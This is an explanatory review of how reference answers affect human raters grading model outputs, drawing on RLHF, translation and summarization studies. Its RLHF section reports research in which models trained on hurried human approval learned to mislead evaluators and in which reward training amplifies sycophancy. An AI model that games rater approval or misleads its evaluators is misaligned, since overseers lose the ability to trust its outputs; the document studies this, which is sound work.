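# Reference answers shown to human raters during grading of model outputs

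## What showing a rater the answer is meant to fix

Companies that build language models employ people, called raters, to judge the models' responses. Raters score single responses or pick the better of two, and the companies use these judgments to measure and train the models. A reference answer, or gold answer, is one that whoever runs the grading accepts as correct, or as good as an expert's. The rater grades the response with this answer alongside it, as a teacher marks exams from an answer key.

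Reference answers are meant to let raters judge a response's content and ignore its polish, but it isn't obvious that this works. A rater with a reference may catch more wrong answers but also mark down correct ones that look different from it, and someone has to write the reference. Few experiments have had people grade the same responses with and without one. Much of the evidence comes from related situations, uses models as raters, or covers only whether raters agree with one another.

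### From verdict to training signal

The usual route from verdicts to a changed model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. From a large number of such picks, developers fit a reward model: a second model that gives every response a number r, chosen so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response raters would pick. In the common Bradley–Terry form,

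P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that raters pick A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write responses with a high r, and penalise it for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Correctness affects this training only through the raters' choices. If they consistently prefer something other than correctness, r reflects that preference in the same way.

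Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a trait more common. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(βr) across the responses the model already writes. Under weak optimisation, this means that responses with the trait must earn a higher reward on average than responses without it. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait that one can score.

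Suppose raters who face two equally correct answers pick the more confident one 60% of the time. The fitted gap in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that began by writing confident and cautious versions equally often will write the confident one 60% of the time after training with β = 1, and 88% of the time with β = 5. A bias that raters share does more damage than random mistakes, which shrink the gaps between rewards without favoring any trait.

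The reward model can also exaggerate the bias it inherits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human preferences with those of reward models and of model judges, which are language models that grade in place of people. It reports that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, and that model judges preferred the sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. These results measure agreement with human taste, not accuracy.

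### What raters go by when they cannot check

A rater with a few minutes and no training in the subject cannot verify most of what a response asserts, but can see its length and tone at once. These cues can be useful when judging people, since someone who knows a subject often speaks about it at length and without hesitation. They are much less useful when judging a language model, which can sound equally confident whether or not its answer is right.

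In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much tone misleads raters. They instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the raters. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers annotated 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

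| Tone of the response | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The assertive responses had the most errors of the three groups by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowd's. The researchers knew what they were looking for and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. A separate group of raters tended to give more assertive responses higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals to answer did.

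Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be correct, based on the question and the model's explanation. They measured how well people separated correct answers from incorrect ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who read the ordinary explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Most participants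 lacked expertise in the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions, so the experiments come close to testing raters who cannot check the answers.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public arena for comparing models, still warns that some voters may judge by length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully, though it does not measure this.

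Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model is trained on verdicts of this kind. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human approves of it, and how much automatic reward it receives. Training raises the reward, in the hope that correctness rises too. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, using the story and a model's argument. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

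After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. The rate of false acceptance, meaning approval of wrong responses, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the story questions with a reward model built for the task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. Less effort does not explain the increase, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

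The result became a standard citation, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later challenged it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original study's code and found that the reward model for the story questions had never received the story. The model being trained had received so little of it that it could not work out the correct answer in 86–88% of examples, though it could still sound right. They reran one setting with a newer base model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story given to both models, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In a reply printed with the December 2025 version of the critique, the original team said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate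 raters who have no time to check a long source.

The 2024 study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Its measurements of the human raters are more reliable, because the critique concerns how the arguments were produced, not how people responded to them. Even before any RLHF, people with the story at hand accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. The rerun is also suggestive, since training moved the model toward correct answers once the grader had something to check against. But the model was given the full story at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the change to the grader.

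### What counts as a reference answer

The shortest kind of reference is a final answer, such as a name, number or phrase. The rater only has to decide whether the response means the same thing. Steyvers and colleagues had both a model and people score trivia answers this way, using the dataset's own answers as references, and the model and the people agreed on 97% of 336 questions. A final answer is quick to use but doesn't help the rater check the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right result through bad reasoning will pass.

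A full solution shows the method as well as the answer. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used each come with a reference solution, and a rater who has one can look for the step where a response departs from it. That step may be a mistake or the start of another valid method, and telling which takes some of the skill that the reference was supposed to replace.

An open-ended task has many good answers, which may share little wording or content. The reference for such a task is usually an expert's essay or summary. It can show the rater what a good answer looks like, but it cannot settle whether a different answer is worse. Expert writing can also contain errors. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models in the same comparison, though Hosking and colleagues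 also give reasons to distrust this kind of crowd judgment.

Unlike a reference answer, a list of known errors describes the particular response under review, such as a bug in a program's loop or a wrong date in a paragraph. The rater confirms each item, and a response cannot lose marks for differing from some other text. The risk is that the rater may miss errors that are not on the list. People often create a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for scoring a response, by breaking a reference answer into parts.

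Two other aids are easy to confuse with a reference answer. One is a source document, such as the story in the reading task. It contains the evidence, but the rater must still find the right passage and draw the right conclusion from it. Raters who had three minutes to do this had a 40% false acceptance rate. The other is a model's verdict, such as a note explaining why the response is wrong. The note may be correct, but nobody has vouched for it, so the rater has to judge it as well as the response. Following the note even where it is wrong is over-reliance. Raters can also over-rely on a reference answer, but in that case the organisers have told them to trust it.

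A correct alternative is a correct response that differs from the reference in wording, method or content. A false rejection occurs when a rater marks down any correct response. Reference bias is the scoring of a response by its resemblance to the reference instead of by its quality. Researchers disagree about how strong this bias is among human raters, especially in research on translation. It is related to anchoring, the tendency to shift a judgment toward a value or answer seen beforehand.

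### Agreement and accuracy

Many studies of grading report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing the right verdict, but for the same reason it cannot establish that the raters are right. Two raters who both approve every long answer and reject every short one agree perfectly, before and after any correction for chance. If length has nothing to do with correctness and half the answers are correct, these raters are right half the time.

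Raters can agree with each other because they all miss the same errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, which the paper describes as good. In the second, crowdworkers recruited in a similar way marked about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did in responses generated without an instruction about tone.

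Reference answers make agreement between raters harder to interpret. Raters who compare a response with the same text will tend to reach the same verdict, even where the text is wrong. We should therefore expect agreement to rise after a reference is introduced, whether or not accuracy improves. To show that accuracy improved, a study needs verdicts established independently of the reference.

### Gains and losses in one formula

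Being able to compare a response with the right answer changes both how often people accept wrong responses and how often they fail to accept right ones. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the task was a puzzle rather than grading text. Participants knew the target pattern and judged whether a model had placed the piece they wanted. Those who saw only the model's message, and not the board, accepted 78.3% of wrong moves and 79.0% of right ones, so they did not distinguish between the two. Those who could see the board accepted 30.1% of wrong moves and 64.8% of right ones. (Asking the model to explain itself counted as not accepting.) The model had chosen correctly in only about 36% of these turns, so the share of sound decisions rose from roughly 42% to 68%.

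For reference answers the bookkeeping needs one more distinction, between correct responses that resemble the reference and correct alternatives:

accuracy = p[m·h + (1 − m)·u] + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Here p is the share of responses that are correct, and m is the share of correct responses that resemble the reference. Raters accept correct responses that resemble the reference at rate h, other correct responses at rate u, and wrong responses at rate f. The first term counts correct responses that the rater accepts, and the second counts wrong responses that the rater rejects.

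All the figures from here on are invented. Take a task where half the responses are correct, and a rater without a reference who accepts 85% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Resemblance plays no part yet, so h and u are both 0.85:

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.725

The rater is right 72.5% of the time. Now supply a reference, and suppose that it cuts false acceptance to 10% and lifts the acceptance of resembling answers to 97%, while the rater accepts only 30% of correct alternatives. If nine in ten correct responses resemble the reference, as they might for questions with a one-word answer, then

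0.5 × (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.30) + 0.5 × 0.90 ≈ 0.90

If only three in ten do, as might happen with essays, the same rater with the same habits gets

0.5 × (0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.30) + 0.5 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70

which is slightly worse than having no reference. The break-even point is at m of about 0.37.

If the organisers can persuade raters to accept 70% of correct alternatives instead of 30%, accuracy at m = 0.3 rises from 70% to about 84%, provided that false acceptance stays at 10%. The reference's effect also depends on how many responses are correct. With m still at 0.3 and the raters' original habits, the reference raises accuracy from 65% to about 82% when only one response in five is correct, because raters then mostly need to reject wrong responses. When nine in ten are correct, it lowers accuracy from 82.5% to about 54%. A reference that helped while a model was poor at a task can therefore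 start to reduce accuracy once the model is good at it, even if the raters don't change.

All of this assumes that the reference is correct, but some reference solutions in mathematics and physics have turned out to be wrong. Suppose that 10% of references are wrong and that raters reach the right verdict on only 20% of those items. This is worse than chance because a rater who trusts a wrong reference approves the responses that match it and rejects correct ones. Accuracy in the favourable case then falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 83%.

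## Translation: does another reference change the score?

How much a reference helps depends heavily on how often raters accept correct answers that differ from it, and researchers have come closest to measuring this with human raters in translation. Almost any sentence has several good translations, so an experimenter can keep a machine's output fixed, change the human translation that raters see beside it, and check whether the scores change. The two best-known studies used the same 100 outputs and reached opposite conclusions.

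### Why raters saw a translation instead of the source

Translation agencies judge a translation by comparing it with the source text. Researchers who build machine translation systems have often used a cheaper method, in which they show the rater the machine's output and a human translation of the same sentence, both in the rater's own language, and ask how much of the meaning the output conveys. For years this was a standard method at WMT, an annual campaign in which research groups submit translation systems for comparison.

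*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons for having raters compare a translation with a reference instead of the source text. People who read one language well are easier to find than people who read two. Bilingual raters also vary in how well they know the source language, which makes their scores less consistent. Rating from the source alone is harder and slower, and a crowdworker who gets both the source and the reference will probably ignore the source or use it only some of the time. In direct assessment, which two of the paper's four authors had helped to design, the rater sees the reference in grey and the machine's output in black, then scores from 0 to 100 how well the output expresses the meaning of the reference.

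Raters score translations faster with a reference than with the source, though how much faster is uncertain. *How do Humans Evaluate Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Abdelali and colleagues, 2015) tracked the eyes of 20 people, half of whom knew Spanish, as they scored Spanish–English translations. The bilingual raters spent 26.5 seconds per translation when they had the source and 17.3 seconds when they had only a reference. But everyone did the source task first and the reference task last, so practice may account for part of the difference.

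Guzmán and colleagues recommended using raters who knew no Spanish and worked from a reference, because their scores varied least from person to person (a standard deviation of 14.1 points on a 100-point scale). But their own data show that consistency proves little. When raters who knew no Spanish had only the Spanish source to compare the translation with, their scores still varied less than those of the bilingual raters (15.1 points against 16.2). Some of them said afterwards that they had mostly judged how readable the English was.

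### Four references for the same hundred outputs

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) directly tested whether the choice of reference matters. They used Chinese news sentences that four teams of professional translators had each put into English under the same guidelines. The four versions still had little wording in common, with an average similarity of 0.33 on Meteor, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms.

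Twenty native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, scored the same 100 machine translations from 1 to 5 for how much of the reference's meaning each expressed. They were split into groups of five, and each group used a different team's translation as the reference. Another five raters, who knew Chinese, used the source sentences instead. Fomicheva and Specia had picked the 100 sentences out of 919 because the machine's output was much closer to some of the references than to others. Reference bias was most likely to appear in these sentences, so any effect would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

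Agreement was low in every condition. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.163 between raters with different references and 0.197 between raters with the same one. It was 0.190 for raters who used the source. Some groups also gave higher scores than others. The last two columns of the table cover one output, "But all this is beyond the control of you", a clumsy but nearly literal translation of the Chinese.

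| Group | Average score, all outputs | BLEU against this reference | Reference for the example | Score for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

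Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters, who favour outputs with the same translation choices as the reference they are shown. They recommended rating against the source unless the number of possible translations is small.

The example only partly supports them. They treat the four references as carrying the same message, but the third makes a weaker claim than the output, since "not everything" leaves some things up to you. Raters had to judge how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, and a rater who took that instruction literally had good reason to deduct points. A translation faithful to the Chinese still loses marks, which is bad for whoever runs the evaluation. But the cause may be a difference in meaning between two human translations, and a rater who ignored wording completely would make the same deduction.

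The group averages also do not fit the idea that raters simply preferred outputs worded like their reference. BLEU, an automatic score, measures this similarity by counting the short word sequences an output shares with a reference. The fourth group gave the highest scores even though the outputs overlapped least with its reference, and the first group gave the lowest scores despite nearly the highest overlap.

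### The reanalysis

Fomicheva and Specia based their statistical argument on the confidence intervals around 0.163 and 0.197, which did not overlap. Ma and colleagues reran the published code, which used a procedure close to the bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many random samples from the data, averages each one and measures how much the averages vary.

Ma and colleagues found four faults. The intervals were labelled 99% but covered much less of the distribution. The code drew only 50 samples, when about 1,000 is usual. It sampled without replacement, so no pair of raters could appear twice in a sample. Each sample also held only 20 pairs of raters, although the data contained 40 pairs who shared a reference and 150 who did not. Correcting the first fault alone made the intervals overlap, even at 95%, and they still overlapped with all four corrected.

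Ma and colleagues also compared the kappas of individual pairs. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a pair who shared a reference and a pair who did not, and in 12% of comparisons between two pairs who each shared a reference.

This removes the original evidence, which came from agreement between raters, but it doesn't show that references have no effect. With five raters in each group and low agreement throughout, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

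The reanalysis is weaker on the average scores. The four group averages range from 1.98 to 2.74, a gap of 0.76 points. Ma and colleagues note that individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97, and infer that the gap between groups might be ordinary variation between people. But this compares averages of single raters with averages of groups of five, and group averages should vary much less.

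The ranges they report allow a rough check. Within the four groups, the gap between the most and least generous rater was 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. If raters' averages are roughly normally distributed, gaps of that size imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 between individuals, and therefore of

0.33 / √5 ≈ 0.15

between groups of five. By chance, four such groups would typically span about 0.3 points. A span of 0.76 would come up perhaps once or twice in a hundred experiments. So the reference probably did change how high the scores were, provided that the groups were otherwise alike. It remains open whether raters were rewarding resemblance, or whether some references simply said more than others and were harder to match.

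### A test with corrected outputs

Ma and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which did not rely on agreement. Professional translators who did not know the experiment's purpose read each machine output with its source and corrected it. A corrected version keeps the machine's acceptable wording, so an output compared with its corrected version should lose points only for real errors.

Crowdworkers then scored the same 100 Chinese–English outputs, plus 70 English–Spanish ones, in two separate runs. They compared each output with its corrected version in one run and with an ordinary reference in the other, and each output received at least 15 ratings per run. If raters mark down a correct translation because its wording differs from the reference, it should score well in the first run and badly in the second.

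The two sets of human scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish. BLEU, which depends on shared wording, correlated with the scores from the first run at only 0.399 and 0.588. Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of reference bias in people.

One output in each language pair broke the pattern by scoring well against its corrected version and poorly against the reference. In the Chinese case, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish case, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo", a simple or unassuming man, while the reference had "un hombre sincero", a sincere one. Ma and colleagues consider both translations correct. Both cases are false rejections of the kinds one would expect, but they were rare.

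There is a kind of bias that this design cannot detect. Because some people score more harshly than others, Ma and colleagues standardised each worker's scores:

z = (x − μ) / s

where x is the score, μ is that worker's average and s is the standard deviation of that worker's scores. Suppose that an ordinary reference costs every output 20 points. Then x and μ both fall by 20 and z stays the same. The correlation would ignore such a shift even without the standardising. Raters could therefore mark down every correct alternative by the same amount as everything else, and the result would still be 0.885.

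A uniform deduction doesn't change the ranking of translation systems, and it cancels out when a rater picks the better of two responses, as is usual in reward model training. But it matters when raters approve or reject single responses, because a correct answer that deserves 90 points but gets 70 will fail a pass mark of 75.

The low quality of the outputs also limits what the result shows. In Fomicheva and Specia's experiment, the 100 Chinese–English outputs averaged between 2 and 2.7 out of 5, so most were poor. Reference bias lowers the scores of correct translations that differ from the reference, and a set of bad translations contains few of those. A correlation across such a set mostly shows that raters can tell bad translations from worse ones, whichever kind of text they see. A correlation of 0.885 also leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained (0.885² ≈ 0.78). Ma and colleagues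 did not score the outputs twice against the same text, which would have shown how much of that variation was noise.

### Bilingual raters with and without the source

The largest test on people came a year later, with better systems and more expert raters. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, analysed scores for nine neural translation systems on 603 sentences from TED talks, in Dutch–German and Romanian–Italian. Bilingual linguists had scored every output both against the source and against a reference. Professional translators had separately corrected all the outputs while looking at the source, producing nine corrected versions of each sentence.

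Bentivogli and colleagues could therefore compare each kind of score with two edit counts. The first is the number of edits between an output and its nearest corrected version, which is a fair indicator of how much was wrong with the output. The second is the number of edits between the output and the reference, which also includes harmless differences. The correlations below are negative because more edits should go with a lower score.

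| Edits needed to reach | Scores given from the source | Scores given from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest corrected version, Dutch–German | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| Nearest corrected version, Romanian–Italian | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| The reference, Dutch–German | −0.19 | −0.36 |
| The reference, Romanian–Italian | −0.21 | −0.36 |

In both language pairs, the scores of linguists who worked from a reference tracked real errors less closely and similarity to the reference more closely. These scores were standardised too, so a uniform deduction cannot explain the difference, and some outputs must have lost more than others for their wording.

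This is the best evidence of reference bias in human raters, and it bears more directly on accuracy than any evidence based on agreement. Its weakness is that the translators who corrected the outputs saw the source, so their corrections may share some judgments with the linguists who also saw it. The effect is also moderate, because scores given from the reference still followed real errors more closely than they followed wording.

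The same data show how far a correct translation can differ from the reference. Translators who corrected the Dutch–German outputs made edits amounting to about 30% of the words, while turning those outputs into the independent reference would have taken 66%. More than half of the distance between the outputs and the reference was therefore differences that the translators saw no need to change.

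The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When most outputs are poor, their errors largely determine the scores, whatever the rater compares the outputs with. Better outputs contain fewer errors, so differences in wording can affect the scores more. That would explain why Ma and colleagues saw little bias in older systems and Bentivogli and colleagues saw more in neural ones, although nobody has tested this by varying only the quality of the outputs.

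Comparisons between whole systems, which average over many sentences, may be less sensitive. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) reports that professional translators' source-based and target-based scores for a group of English–German systems correlated at 0.90. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the match could be close or rather loose.

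### Is the source a neutral standard?

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that only the source can settle whether a translation is faithful. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. A translator may have to choose one reading, or may do so out of habit. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a rater without the source, however careful, will mark down a translation that makes it Ravi's or keeps the ambiguity. Gain and colleagues test automatic metrics, not people, but this part of their argument applies to both.

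Raters who score translations against the source may prefer ones that haven't been reworded. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to reword two sets of good German translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters then scored the original and reworded sets from 0 to 100 against the English source. Rewording lowered the first set's score from 85.3 to 81.8 and the second's from 86.7 to 80.8.

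Some of the paraphrases may have lost a little meaning. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the drop occurred because raters can more easily check a translation that keeps the source's word order. If so, these raters were also scoring by resemblance, but to the source's structure. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so the drop of 3.5 to 6 points is an upper estimate of this bias.

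Many evaluators have nevertheless switched from references to the source text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) calls source-based rating more reliable overall, citing Bentivogli and colleagues. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) describes 2.3 million sentences that bilingual raters scored without seeing a reference. The drawback is that every rater must know both languages, whereas reference-based rating needs a bilingual translator only once per sentence.

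### When the reference is the weaker translation

References can also affect claims about how good machine translation has become. At WMT 2019, the best German–English system scored about as well as a human translation, which led to a claim of human parity. Raters had scored both against a second human translation, used as the reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) reports that the machine's output resembled this reference much more than the competing human translation did. Its BLEU score against the reference was 35.9 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 21.9 for the human translation.

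Toral then had two professional translators and one bilingual non-translator rank all three texts side by side for 317 sentences. They saw the German source with its context and did not know which text was the reference. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each rater preferred the first text, followed by the percentage on which they preferred the second. The remaining sentences were ties.

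| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing human translation vs. machine | 46–34 | 57–35 | 19–66 |
| Reference vs. machine | 39–40 | 42–46 | 22–59 |
| Competing human translation vs. reference | 49–35 | 56–37 | 30–40 |

The two translators thought the competing translation was the best of the three, and found no significant difference between the machine translation and the reference. If they are right, WMT compared a good translation with a worse reference, and may have scored it lower for being different. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the claim of parity, and recommends that evaluators avoid reference-based rating in principle.

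The third rater, who was not a translator, weakens that conclusion. This rater put the machine first, the reference second and the competing human translation last. Reference bias would produce the same order, but this rater had not been told to treat any of the texts as a standard. At WMT 2019, crowdworkers made most of the judgments and machine translation researchers made the rest, so the raters' lack of training as translators could explain the parity result even if the reference had no effect. Toral changed the reference, the raters, the amount of context and the scoring method at once, with only three raters for this language pair, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed.

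Ratings made without a reference can also be unsound. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) claimed that Microsoft's system had reached parity with human translators on Chinese–English news. To avoid reference bias, Microsoft's researchers had raters judge the translations against the source text. Toral recounts that later work refuted the claim because some of the source texts were themselves translations, raters saw each sentence in isolation, and the raters weren't translators.

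### Human references after 2024

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) shows that weak references, once an occasional problem, have become common. In some WMT campaigns, annotators score the human reference the same way as each system's output, by marking every error and weighting it by severity. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it ranked 2nd of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and 8th of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references ranked 6th and 9th of 19.

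Over the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments carried at least one marked error. In 2024 alone the range was 19% to 48%. These percentages partly reflect how strict the annotators were, since the language pairs with the worst references also had the most marked errors in machine output. Many of the reference errors were minor matters of style, but wrong names and similar slips made up 3% to 15% of them in the three datasets that list such slips separately. When the names differ, a rater who has only the reference cannot tell whether the reference or the output is wrong.

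Kim and colleagues used these findings to test automatic metrics, and their study did not test how raters respond to a flawed reference. They cite Ma and colleagues as having shown that annotators with poor references are more biased, but the 2017 paper contains no such result, and its conclusion supports the opposite view.

Moving toward the reference usually improved an output when the reference was better than every system. Some systems now rank above the reference, so an output can differ from it because the output is better, and a rater who looks only for the reference's meaning cannot reward the improvement. A smaller study, *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), had a similar result. Two professional evaluators compared Japanese–English translations of material from 33 companies and found fewer errors in translations by language models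 that had received a description of the purpose than in the human ones.

### What expert raters add

Another option is to give raters neither the source nor a reference. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators rate Brazilian Portuguese output this way, with the whole document in view, and again a week later with the English source. For a single system, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5 without the source and 3.8 with it. The translators marked an average of 24 errors without the source and 29 with it.

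One translator marked 6 errors without the source and 17 with it, a difference the averages hide. That part of the study had four raters and 41 sentences, and it mainly shows that experts notice many errors from the translation alone. It provides little evidence about fluent mistranslations that nobody can spot without knowing the original.

Who rates a translation may matter more than which text they see beside it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's annotators with better-qualified ones who followed the same protocol. The WMT annotators marked 0.65 errors per segment, and the better-qualified group marked 3.34. A third group, which used a more thorough protocol, marked 4.66. The fivefold difference under the same protocol suggests that ordinary raters miss many errors, although a longer list of errors is not necessarily more accurate.

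Work at that level of skill takes much longer. The most thorough group took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for the WMT annotators. At those rates, 100 segments take about ten and a half hours instead of just under one.

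## Summaries: the same texts rated with and without a reference

Two good summaries of the same article can differ in content as well as wording, because a summary, unlike a translation, has to leave out most of its source. A rater who compares one with the other may therefore mark it down for choosing different facts. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* by having one pool of crowdworkers score the same summaries with and without a reference, which is a more direct test than anyone has run for translation. They had no independent judgment of which summaries were good, so their results show how closely the rating methods agree, but not how accurate they are.

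### Four ways to score the same summaries

The researchers took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with short human-written summaries, and gathered summaries of them from 12 automatic systems. The systems date from about 2020 to 2022 and are now only of historical interest.

Three workers scored every summary under each of four conditions. In the no-document condition, they saw only the summaries, imagined the article and rated how good each summary seemed. In the article-only condition, they judged whether the summary covered all the important points and nothing else. In the reference-only condition, they judged how similar the summary's information was to the reference's, ignoring wording. All three of these ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5. In the fourth condition, workers used a checklist of facts from the reference to mark which ones the summary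 contained.

The table shows how the systems' average scores correlated across conditions, and how each set of scores correlated with the average length of a system's summaries.

| | No document | Article only | Reference only | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 0.926 | −0.061 | 0.048 |
| Article only | 0.926 | – | −0.247 | −0.093 |
| Reference only | −0.061 | −0.247 | – | 0.762 |
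| Summary length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

Workers with the article scored the systems almost exactly as workers with neither text did. Scores from workers with the reference had no visible relation to either group's. The sample is only twelve systems, though. The 95% interval is about 0.75 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.926, but −0.72 to 0.38 for the correlation of −0.247, so the article-only and reference-only scores could be moderately related in either direction.

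### Length and first impressions

The simplest explanation for the 0.926 is that workers hardly used the article. Each task covered all the summaries of one article and paid $1 to $3, which is 5 to 15 minutes of work at the intended rate of $12 an hour. That is little time to read a news story and judge a dozen summaries of it.

Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers individually, over around 20 examples. A worker's article-only scores correlated more strongly with the same worker's no-document scores (0.404) than with other workers' article-only scores (0.188). The sample is tiny, and someone who cares about clear sentences will reward them in both conditions, which could explain part of the higher correlation.

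Both groups without a reference preferred longer summaries, which may have been because longer summaries have room for more facts. Across the 12 systems, the averages that Liu and colleagues published give a correlation of about 0.76 between a summary's length and the share of the reference's facts it contained. Workers who compared whole summaries with the reference had a reason to prefer shorter ones. The references averaged 55 words and every system averaged more, up to 78, so extra length usually meant material that the reference lacked.

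Length also explains much of the conflict between the conditions. A partial correlation estimates how two sets of scores, x and y, would be related among systems whose summaries were equally long (z is length):

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

For article-only and reference-only scores this gives

(−0.247 + 0.875 × 0.550) / √((1 − 0.875²)(1 − 0.550²)) ≈ 0.58

The negative correlation becomes positive. The same calculation for no-document and reference-only scores gives 0.86. These figures are rough, but they limit what one can claim for the reference. It removed the reward for length, but it may not have removed the reward for other things that make a summary look good, because systems that made a good first impression for their length also did well against the reference. Those systems may simply have chosen better content too.

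The link almost disappears for individual summaries of the same article, where the reference-only scores correlated at 0.06 with the no-document scores and 0.07 with the article-only scores. Adjusting for length barely changes this. Noise in the workers' scores would lower these correlations in any case.

### GPT-3 in first and last place

The workers also scored summaries by a 2022 version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained partly on outputs that people rated highly, and compared it with three smaller models. In the conditions without a reference, they scored the human-written references too, without knowing which summaries those were.

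| Summary by | Average words | No document | Article only | Reference only | Share of reference's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Human (the reference) | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first without a reference and last with one. Length cannot explain why it beat BART, since their summaries were equally long.

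The reference may have corrected for raters' taste in style. GPT-3 already led in the ratings when workers had no article, so its appeal did not depend on how well it reported the news. Liu and colleagues warn that open-ended ratings may be too high for any model trained on human feedback.

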